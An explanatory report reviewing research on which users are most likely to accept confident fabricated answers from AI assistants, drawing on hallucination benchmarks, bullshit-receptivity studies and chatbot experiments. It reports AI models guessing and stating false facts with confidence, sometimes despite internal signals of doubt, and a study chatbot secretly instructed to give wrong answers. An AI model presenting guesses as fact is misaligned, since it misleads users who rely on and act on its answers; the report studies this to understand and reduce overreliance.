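# Which users are most vulnerable to confident fabricated answers from AI assistants

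## What is a confident fabricated answer, and what makes a user vulnerable to one?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a program that writes by predicting the next word from patterns in a vast body of text. Most of what they state on well-documented subjects is right, but their false statements usually come in the same fluent, assured prose as the true ones. Researchers often call these false statements hallucinations. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites an Ipsos survey in which 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. Not all of them will believe the hallucinations they encounter, and psychologists have long studied traits that might explain the difference, including a tendency to be impressed by grand-sounding statements, discomfort with numbers and a poor grasp of medical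 information. If these traits affect who believes hallucinations, the users most at risk can be identified in advance.

### What counts as a fabricated answer

A fabricated answer is a false statement that an AI assistant has made up and presents as fact. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, contains an example. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu (British thermal units) per short ton, to one decimal place. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) grades four sample replies. "24.8" is correct, and "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. A reply that admits uncertainty and mentions the need to check a reliable table counts as not attempted. The fabricated answer, "28.0 million Btu per short ton", is incorrect.

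That last reply is the fabricated one. It is about 13% too high, but it has the right unit and the right number of decimals, so a reader who did not already know the figure could not tell from its form that it was wrong. The vague "25" is less precise but not misleading, and a reader who gets the admission of uncertainty has to look up the figure in the table.

Assistants can also do harm without stating anything false. In *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, and compiled a typology of poor answers: oversimplified, exaggerated, outdated, or missing a critical detail. One professional gave the example of advice to "set boundaries" with a violent partner, which sounds sensible but can provoke more violence. Such answers differ from fabricated ones because checking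 the facts would not expose them.

A fabricated answer also differs from a lie. A liar believes one thing and states another, intending to deceive. Shao argues that a language model has neither the belief nor the intent. The claim about intent seems safe for ordinary factual errors. The claim about belief is less clear, because *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that larger models carry usable internal signals of how likely they are to be right. A model may therefore give "28.0" as the heating value of coke while its internal signals mark the number as doubtful. For the user, the practical difference is that a fabricated answer has no motive behind it, so asking what the speaker stands to gain, which helps with a salesman, doesn't help here.

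An answer is a borderline case when the AI repeats someone else's fabrication as fact. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A person had made up the story, but readers who believed the summary were as misinformed as if the AI had made it up.

### Why models guess

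*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident fabricated answers to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and it makes errors for statistical reasons when nothing in that text distinguishes true statements from false ones of the same form. Later, developers tune and compare models on tests that reward right answers and give nothing for "I don't know". This scoring encourages models to guess, as it would a student facing a hard exam question.

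Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing scores better however small p is. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. Jackson and colleagues consider deducting half a point instead in a future version, which would lower the break-even probability to one third.

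Training on human ratings also encourages confident fabrication. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the automatic scoring that developers derive from those ratings reproduces this preference. A plausible invention therefore scores higher than an admission of not knowing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also credits Xu and colleagues with a theoretical result that every language model must hallucinate on some possible inputs. The result doesn't specify how often this happens, and in practice the rate varies enormously between models.

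In AA-Omniscience each model works without web search or other tools, under an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate, in effect a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially correct answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Developers can clearly bring the rate down. OpenAI's fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, alongside a modest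 gain in accuracy (Artificial Analysis, September 2026), before rising again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

These percentages exclude the questions a model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, so it answered about 5% of all the questions wrongly. For Claude Opus 5.5 the firm gives a net score of 48, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that this score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Combined with the model's 50% guessing rate, that implies roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. A model that guesses less often can still give more wrong answers if it gets few questions right. On the original 2025 version of the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a guessing rate of 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly.

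Even the share of wrong answers on this test is a poor guide to daily use. Only an expert in the field should be able to answer the questions, and assistants with web search can look many of them up. The grading is also strict: "1.5" counts as wrong where the reference is software version "1.5.0". On the other hand, few people start a conversation by telling the assistant that it may say it doesn't know, which probably makes guessing more common outside the test. And because the test asks for only the bare answer, it doesn't measure the confident tone an assistant would normally use. The figures do show that guessing is still common in some of the strongest models, and that a person's exposure to it depends a good deal on which assistant they use.

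### From a wrong answer to a loss

A false statement on a screen has not yet hurt anyone. The harm that a person can expect over, say, a year is a product of five things:

expected harm = number of questions asked × chance that an answer is wrong × chance that the user accepts a wrong answer × chance that the user then acts on it × size of the loss

Suppose a person asks 1,000 questions a year and 50 of the answers (5%) are wrong. The person accepts half of the wrong answers, acts on a fifth of those accepted, and loses $20 each time, for a total of $100 from five losses. A more sceptical neighbour, otherwise the same, accepts only a quarter of the wrong answers but loses $200 because they ask four times as many questions.

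A user can be vulnerable at any of the five links. People differ in how much they ask. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 mostly German and Swiss respondents, of whom 36% used language models daily and 18% monthly or less. The chance that an answer is wrong depends on the assistant, the subject and possibly who is asking. Acceptance means taking the assistant's answer as one's own, and accepting a wrong answer is overreliance. Users can still check an answer after accepting it and before acting on it, but many don't. The paper cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. The loss depends on what the answer was for. A wrong heating value is harmless in a quiz but expensive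 in a fuel contract. Air Canada ended up in a legal dispute because its chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares.

Multiplying averages in this way assumes that the links are independent, and they probably are not. About 11% of the respondents in the survey by Ryser and colleagues described adjusting their trust to the situation. One would trust an answer fully when a mistake did not matter, but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. If people check most when they have most to lose, multiplying the averages overstates the harm to them. However, these are self-reports, and people cannot report a well-made fabrication that they took for the truth. About 68% of the respondents reported having met a hallucination, and more than half of those recognised it by the poor quality of the content.

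Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong and can count how many each person accepts. The main measure of vulnerability below is therefore the acceptance rate for wrong answers, though it covers only one of the five links.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Users may accept few wrong answers because they spot the errors or because they believe hardly anything an assistant produces. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, distinguishes these two causes.

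Suppose every answer leaves the user with some impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so the bell curves for right and wrong answers overlap. The distance between the two peaks is the user's sensitivity, d′, which measures how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The user accepts every answer whose impression lies above a threshold, c. Both d′ and c are expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely values typically spread around their average.

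Let H be the acceptance rate for right answers and F the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Thus z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A negative c means ready acceptance of any answer, and a positive c means reluctance.

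Take two users, Anna and Ben:

| | Accepts right answers (H) | Accepts wrong answers (F) | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 60% | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Ben | 60% | 22% | 0.25 | −0.77 | 1.03 | 0.26 |

Ben is no better than Anna at telling right answers from wrong ones. Anna looks far more gullible by F alone because Ben demands more of any answer before accepting it. If each of them gets 100 answers, ten of them wrong, Anna accepts six of the wrong ones and 81 of the right ones, while Ben accepts about two of the wrong ones and only 54 of the right ones. Ben's caution prevents about four errors but loses 27 good answers, which is a sensible trade only if accepting a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. That is surely true for a drug dose but not for an actor's name. If half the answers were wrong,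 the caution would be worthwhile even where an error did slightly less harm than a right answer did good.

Ryser and colleagues call relying on a system more than it deserves "overtrust" and relying on it less than it deserves "undertrust". Moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other, but higher sensitivity reduces both. A person who accepted 90% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones, with a d′ of about 2, would accept nearly as few wrong answers as Ben and reject no more right answers than Anna. An experiment that shows people only wrong answers measures how often they accept wrong answers (F) but not how often they accept right ones (H), so researchers can't use it to distinguish such a person from Ben.

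Studies that look for vulnerable groups mostly report how strongly a trait is associated with acceptance, usually as a correlation or an odds ratio. A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an outcome change between two groups, or with each step on a scale. Anna accepts 60% of wrong answers and Ben accepts 22%, so her odds of accepting one are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and his are 22 to 78, or 0.28. The odds ratio is about 5.3, but Anna's acceptance rate is only 2.7 times Ben's. When an outcome is as common as accepting an assistant's answer, an odds ratio makes the gap between two groups look wider than the ratio of their rates does.

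## Are people who find meaning in empty statements also taken in by AI fabrications?

Bullshit receptivity is the tendency to find meaning or truth in impressive-sounding statements that have none. People who score high on it believe slightly more false news headlines, so they may well accept more fabricated AI answers too. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and there are good reasons to expect a weak link.

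Psychologists use "bullshit" as a technical term, which they took from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He argued that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, wants to impress people and doesn't care whether the statement is true.

### How psychologists measure receptivity

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, took ten sentences from two websites that string vague buzzwords together at random. One of the sites draws its vocabulary from Deepak Chopra's tweets. A typical sentence is "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". The correct grammar matters because it suggests that somebody meant something. Participants rated each sentence from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), and a person's average rating was their receptivity score.

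In the first study, 279 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo in Canada gave the random sentences an average rating of 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students averaged above 3, and only 18% averaged below 2. In the second study, 187 American online workers also rated real tweets by Chopra that the researchers had picked for their vagueness. Ratings of the tweets and of the random sentences correlated at 0.88, so the scale measures more than a reaction to computer-generated nonsense.

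Students who were more receptive to empty statements did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer (a correlation of −0.33), and on a vocabulary test (−0.37). The correlation with numeracy was only −0.13 in the first study, which used three questions and got unreliable scores, but −0.25 in the second, which used nine. Receptive people in the second study also had more faith in their intuition (0.30), believed more in the paranormal (0.35), and were readier to accept a statement such as "A rock lives for a long time" as literally true (0.45). Receptivity had no significant relation to need for cognition, so whether people stop to think seems to matter more than whether they say they enjoy thinking.

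People can score high because they don't notice that a sentence is empty (low sensitivity) or because they rate any sentence generously (a low threshold). Pennycook and colleagues added control statements in a third study, with 114 participants, to separate the two. These were motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and mundane facts, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". Average ratings were 3.05 for the quotations, 2.72 for the nonsense and 1.44 for the mundane facts.

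People who did well on a set of reasoning problems gave the nonsense lower ratings (−0.33) but rated the quotations much as others did (−0.12, not significant), as we would expect if they noticed that the nonsense was empty. But 22 of the 114 participants gave unusually high ratings even to the mundane facts. These people also rated the nonsense higher and did worse on the reasoning problems, so some of the link between reasoning and receptivity came from a general tendency to give high ratings.

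A fourth study, with 232 people, gave less support to the idea that some people have a special talent for detecting nonsense. Good reasoners now gave lower ratings to both the nonsense (−0.21) and the quotations (−0.14). The correlation between reasoning and telling the two apart, which the researchers measured as the gap between a person's ratings of each, fell from 0.23 to a non-significant 0.10. People who rated the nonsense highly also tended to rate the quotations highly (a correlation of 0.43). A receptivity score alone therefore reflects both sensitivity and threshold, much as an acceptance rate for wrong answers does.

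### Nonsense in scientific language

Physics jargon reads more like an assistant's answer about coal coke than a Chopra tweet does. In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) built a scale from such jargon by replacing the central words of real physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary. One statement concerns "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Across three studies, 1,948 Americans rated how truthful such statements were and also completed the original scale.

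The two kinds of receptivity correlated at 0.60, although the researchers had expected them to be unrelated or even opposed, since people who like spiritual language might dislike science. Receptivity therefore isn't confined to one style of writing, which is the most encouraging finding in this literature for anyone hoping to extend it to AI.

About 900 of the participants also rated ten genuine laws and could barely tell them from the nonsense, giving the laws an average of 3.01 and the nonsense 2.75. Those who believed the nonsense also tended to believe the real laws (a correlation of 0.62). Lay readers understand neither, so the ratings mostly reflect a general willingness to believe something that sounds like physics. A user who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar field is in much the same position.

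Neither basic scientific knowledge nor distrust of science did much to help people reject scientific nonsense. In the third study, scores on a short quiz of scientific facts had almost no relation to belief in the nonsense after controlling for the original scale. Social conservatives reported less belief in science (a correlation of −0.44), yet they rated scientific nonsense as slightly more truthful (0.18). A general habit of agreeing with survey items explained little of this pattern. These correlations are mostly small, but they suggest that distrusting a source in general is different from doubting a particular sentence.

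### Persuaders and poor self-assessment

PsyPost's *New study suggests you can bullshit some bullshitters* describes two kinds of bullshitting: stretching the truth to impress or persuade others, and dodging a question when a direct answer could hurt someone's reputation. In three studies with 826 people in all, Littrell and colleagues found that those who often bullshit to persuade were themselves more susceptible to several kinds of misleading information. According to *You can’t bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)*, this held even after the researchers allowed for differences in cognitive ability and analytic thinking.

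People receptive to empty statements also seem to be poor judges of their own performance. *Bullshit receptivity associated with poorer metacognitive accuracy and illusory feelings of success* (Hedrih, 2023) reports two studies by Tim George and Marta Mielicki, each with about 100 online workers. In the first, participants predicted how well they would do at finding a word that links several others, then tried a set of these puzzles, some of which had no solution. Highly receptive people's predictions were no better than guesses, and they had trouble telling which puzzles were solvable. When asked to think of new uses for an object, they produced fewer ideas than others but overestimated their creativity. In the second study, they did as well as others on word analogies and recall but still overestimated how well they would do.

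Someone who can't tell a solvable word puzzle from an unsolvable one may also fail to notice when an AI's answer goes beyond what they can judge for themselves, and so may not check a fabricated one. This is an extrapolation from word puzzles and small samples.

### From empty statements to false ones

Fabricated answers are false but have a clear meaning, unlike the scale items, so studies in which people judged meaningful claims are more relevant. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, measured 15 traits, including receptivity on the original ten-item scale, and then asked participants to judge 80 statements, half of them false. In one study, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged political headlines. In the other, 222 people, mostly British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines.

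The researchers calculated each person's sensitivity and threshold, and also their "myside bias", which is how much lower a person's threshold is for claims that suit their own views. Four traits were associated with acceptance of false claims and with sensitivity in both studies. The correlations were as follows, with the political study first in each cell and the vaccine study second:

| Trait | Acceptance of false claims | Sensitivity | Threshold |
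|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | −0.19 / −0.27 | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.02 / −0.01 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.31 / −0.36 | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.15 / 0.08 |
| Bullshit receptivity | 0.29 / 0.24 | −0.25 / −0.22 | −0.14 / −0.07 |
| Conspiracy mentality | 0.31 / 0.39 | −0.14 / −0.48 | −0.23 / 0.06 |

Actively open-minded thinking is a readiness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own opinions, and conspiracy mentality is a general inclination to suspect secret plots. None of the 15 traits was reliably associated with the threshold in both studies, or with myside bias. For example, conscientious and agreeable people had slightly higher thresholds for political headlines, but not for statements about vaccines. Self-esteem and the need to belong had no reliable relation to any of the measures of interest here. Grandiose narcissism correlated with sensitivity at about −0.24 in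 both studies, but in the vaccine study the link faded once the researchers allowed for attitudes to vaccines.

Receptivity was associated mainly with low sensitivity, although the researchers had predicted from earlier work that it would be associated with a low threshold. Receptive people's extra errors were therefore not simply a side effect of being more open to true claims.

Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, partly disagree. They asked 634 people at five Chilean universities, nearly all of them students, to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19. Receptivity correlated at 0.28 with acceptance of false headlines, −0.21 with sensitivity and −0.19 with the threshold. The threshold estimate is unreliable, because people's thresholds on the odd- and even-numbered headlines correlated at only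 0.21. Participants were also very good at the task, accepting only 9% of the false headlines. Still, the correlation between receptivity and threshold was negative in all three samples, so receptive people may be slightly more willing to accept any claim, though the evidence that they have lower sensitivity is stronger.

Correlations this small can't identify vulnerable individuals. In the political study, participants accepted 28% of the false headlines on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If acceptance rises steadily with receptivity and both follow a bell curve, the most receptive fifth would accept about 34% of false headlines and the least receptive fifth about 22%. The same calculation for the vaccine study gives 28% and 20%. People within each fifth would still differ almost as much as people in the whole sample.

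Receptivity also overlaps with the other three traits in the table. Hubeny and colleagues found that one underlying factor, which they call reflective open-mindedness, accounts for most of the relation between the four traits and sensitivity. Receptivity had no reliable relation to sensitivity beyond that factor. Asking people to rate random sentences may therefore indirectly measure how reflective they are.

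Other factors account for much of the difference between people. In the political study, a person's threshold on half of the headlines predicted which false but congenial headlines they accepted in the other half more strongly than their sensitivity did. In the vaccine study, myside bias was often at least as strong a predictor as sensitivity. People clearly differ in how readily they accept claims, but researchers don't yet know which traits to look for.

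### Would the link carry over to an AI's answers?

The main argument against transfer is that readers detect an empty scale item and a fabricated answer in different ways. A reader can discover that "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" is empty by asking what it means. The invented heating value of coke has a clear meaning, so a reader can expose it only by knowing the subject or looking it up.

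The word "bullshit" obscures the difference between empty statements and fabricated answers because it is used for both. Some researchers argue that it describes language models' false statements better than "hallucination" does because, as The Decoder reports, they think these systems are not trying to convey information at all. This is Frankfurt's sense of the word, which concerns how a statement is produced. The receptivity scales instead test whether people notice that a statement has no content. A fabricated answer can be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense and still be precise.

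Even when people look for bullshit in AI text, they rarely agree on where it is. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports two studies, one with 1,200 people and one with 300, in which participants judged text from language models. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Vague categories may partly explain this, but if AI text contained signs of emptiness as blatant as those in the scale items, agreement should have been higher.

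However, the headline studies show that receptivity does predict belief in some meaningful but false statements. If it measured only the ability to notice missing content, it shouldn't have predicted belief in false claims about vaccines. The broader habit behind it, taking fluent sentences at face value, could easily extend to chatbot answers. Some fabricated answers also contain a clue for a reader who stops to think, such as an impossible date or a total that doesn't add up.

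It is harder to judge how far the headline results apply to AI fabrications. A false headline about politics or vaccines often clashes with what a reflective reader already knows, but an invented figure usually doesn't. Half of the claims in the studies by Hubeny and colleagues were false, and participants knew they were judging truth. In the political study, they also rejected more than half of the true headlines. People who ask an assistant a question usually get a correct answer and want to use it, so they probably accept answers much more readily than those participants accepted headlines. No trait in those studies reliably predicted how readily participants accepted claims.

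*New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people were more likely to believe false information from someone indifferent to the truth than from a liar. If the same applies to assistants, users in general would be more likely to believe fabricated answers, not just those who find meaning in empty statements.

### Belief in made-up AI predictions

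*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this with AI. Its 238 participants filled in sham astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing, which the researchers had made up but attributed to an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants got favourable predictions and half got unfavourable ones, and everyone rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal the predictions seemed on a seven-point scale.

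Participants found the AI predictions fairly convincing. Favourable AI predictions had an estimated baseline validity rating of 5.1 out of 7. Astrological predictions scored about 0.7 points lower, and unfavourable predictions from any source about 1.2 points lower. Participants who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, even after the researchers allowed for the other traits they had measured.

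An analytic cognitive style did not make people more sceptical of the AI predictions. Lee and colleagues measured this style by combining a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test with a need-for-cognition questionnaire. If anything, people who scored higher found the predictions slightly more valid. Each extra point on the combined score went with a rise of 0.13 points in perceived validity, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of −0.01 to 0.26. The estimated effects on perceived reliability and usefulness were close to zero.

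Gullibility didn't predict belief either (−0.02 per point, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.01). This null result is weaker evidence than it looks because participants rated their own gullibility just after rating the predictions, when those who had believed them had a reason not to admit to being easily fooled. Familiarity with AI made no clear difference.

Paranormal belief and a positive attitude to AI did go with greater belief in the AI predictions. People one standard deviation above average in paranormal belief rated the predictions' validity about 0.4 points higher, and those one standard deviation above average in positive attitude to AI rated it about 0.35 points higher. People more interested in investing also tended to believe the predictions more, while more conscientious people tended to believe them less.

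Lee and colleagues did not measure bullshit receptivity, so there is only weak reason to think that receptive people would have believed the AI predictions too. Paranormal belief correlates with both receptivity and belief in the predictions, but these correlations are so modest that the correlation between receptivity and belief in the predictions could be positive, negative or zero.

Their predictions also differed greatly from fabricated answers, because a forecast of how someone will invest is neither true nor false when they read it. The researchers showed no sound predictions for comparison, so they could not calculate sensitivity. The task looks more like one that the psychologist Bertram Forer set his students in 1949. Pennycook and colleagues recount that Forer gave each student the same vague personality sketch from an astrology book, and that every student accepted at least 8 of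 its 13 statements as accurate. People who believe vague, flattering statements about themselves won't necessarily believe an invented drug dose.

No published study seems to have measured bullshit receptivity and acceptance of wrong chatbot answers in the same people. Going by the headline studies, the correlation is probably positive but below the 0.24 to 0.29 they found, and close to zero for fabrications that a reader can expose only by looking them up. An experiment could test this by having several hundred people rate random sentences and genuine quotations and then, on another day, accept or reject a mixture of right and fabricated chatbot answers. Some fabrications would contain an internal contradiction, and others would be detectable only with outside knowledge. Researchers could then see whether receptivity predicts sensitivity, threshold or neither, and whether it matters only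 for fabrications that careful reading can expose.

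## Do reflective and numerate users resist wrong AI answers?

In the headline studies, people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true claims from false ones, so they might also be harder for a chatbot to mislead. Experiments with reasoning puzzles partly support this. When a chatbot is wrong, accuracy falls less among people who reason well or enjoy thinking, although trust in AI seems to matter more than either trait. On questions that people can't work out for themselves, neither reflection nor numeracy has shown a clear benefit, but the only evidence is one small experiment that could easily have missed a benefit.

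### What the tests measure

The psychologist Shane Frederick introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. Most people's first thought is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The test is meant to measure whether people doubt their first answer, since the math is easy once they do.

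The CRT also measures arithmetic skill, and psychologists have long argued about how much. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), which introduces a newer measure, cites papers on that dispute and on whether the CRT still works with people who have seen its questions before. One version, used in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026), includes a question about the chance of getting at least one head in three coin flips. The answer is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%. Only 8.4% of participants got it right, compared with 90% for the easiest question in the same test. Somebody who never learned to calculate such probabilities would probably get it wrong however long they reflected. A later version, the CRT-2, relies less on arithmetic. One of its questions is what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place (the answer is second, not first).

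Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys thinking, which can differ from how well they think. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced a questionnaire to measure it in 1982, in which people rate how well statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" describe them.

Numeracy tests involve calculations with percentages and risks. An easy question is what percentage of tickets win a car if the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000 (the answer is 0.1%). A harder one, from the Berlin Numeracy Test, describes a forest where 20% of the mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. Test-takers have to work out the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red. Out of 1,000 mushrooms, 200 are red, and 40 of those are poisonous. 40 of the other 800 are poisonous too, so the answer is 50%, although many people would guess 20%.

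### A chatbot that was wrong on purpose

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how people use a chatbot on Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) questions when they don't know whether it is right. Its three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person answering one question. Participants typed their own answers to seven questions, which the researchers had reworded so that people would not recognise them.

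Most participants could open a chat window and consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others (10 cents for the ball question). It gave a short explanation with either answer. Participants never had to consult it or follow its suggestions.

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The 121 without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

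These two rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62 and a threshold (c) of about −1.14, since z(92.7%) is 1.45 and z(79.8%) is 0.83. These users were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than Anna in the earlier example, whose d′ was 1.03, and more inclined to accept both kinds. The estimate of d′ is probably a little low because it mixes people with different thresholds. It also covers only questions where people chose to ask for help, which may be the ones they found hardest.

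The 79.8% figure is too high as a measure of the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. Many people who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake on their own.

Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of the questions where it was wrong. Assuming it made no difference when they didn't consult it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528) when they did. People followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they looked at, and by this rough estimate, they would otherwise have been right in about 27 of those cases.

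The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without. Their confidence didn't fall reliably as they faced more wrong answers.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

Studies 2 and 3 repeated the experiment under different conditions. In Study 2, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds per question. In Study 3, with 450 people, about half earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after consulting it, with d′ and c calculated as before:

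| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

With 30 seconds per question, people followed the chatbot's right and wrong answers about equally often. They weren't much more selective without a time limit, and the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. Time pressure clearly made people worse at the puzzles. Accuracy on a question without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, and accuracy on the questions with it fell by a similar amount.

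Pay and feedback had a much clearer effect. People rejected 42% of the wrong answers instead of 20% and followed slightly more of the right ones, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped. I would guess feedback accounted for much of the benefit, since it shows people within a few questions that the chatbot makes mistakes. Outside the laboratory, nobody immediately tells users whether the answer they accepted was right. Even with pay and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

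### Which people resisted

Participants also rated their trust in AI, filled in a short need-for-cognition questionnaire and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Across all three experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave estimated how much each trait widened or narrowed that gap:

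| Trait | Effect on the gap per standard deviation (95% interval) | Gap for people one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | × 2.81 (2.36 to 3.34) | about 45 times |
| Need for cognition | × 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | about 13 times |
| Fluid intelligence | × 0.69 (0.57 to 0.83) | about 11 times |

These ratios are so large partly because they compare the odds for the same person on the same question. The raw percentages in Study 1 give a ratio of about 5. Clever people and people who enjoy thinking still did far better when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, and trust made much more difference than either trait.

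The figure for trust may be too high, because participants rated their trust after the puzzles. Someone who had caught the chatbot in a mistake would naturally report less trust, so some of the link may exist because resisting wrong answers lowered trust.

People can be less affected by a chatbot's wrong answers if they consult it less or reject more of what it offers. In Study 1, need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, was mainly associated with consulting the chatbot less (odds ratio 0.65 per standard deviation). Its relation to following wrong answers was unclear (0.74, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.51). People who enjoy thinking may therefore have been protected mainly because they used the chatbot less, which also meant missing right answers. Higher fluid intelligence was associated with following far fewer of the wrong answers (0.23).

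Need for cognition appears more protective in another analysis of all three experiments. When people consulted a wrong chatbot, they adopted its answer 73% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 20% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7% of the time. Each additional standard deviation of need for cognition roughly halved the odds of adopting the wrong answer rather than correcting it (odds ratio 0.46), and fluid intelligence had a slightly larger effect (0.37). But correcting the chatbot required solving the puzzle, so this analysis partly measures puzzle-solving ability.

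Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article from the researchers' own business school, calls the patterns consistent across the studies. But in Study 2, need for cognition and fluid intelligence did not predict who followed the chatbot, although trust again did (with an odds ratio of about 2.5). That analysis seems to have counted right and wrong answers together, so the effects would cancel out if intelligent people followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The result suggests that intelligent people don't have a higher threshold for following the chatbot, but it provides little evidence about how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

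*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a review, also lists a low need for cognition as a risk factor for overreliance. Among the traits on a persuasion questionnaire in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a low need for cognition had the clearest link with being persuaded.

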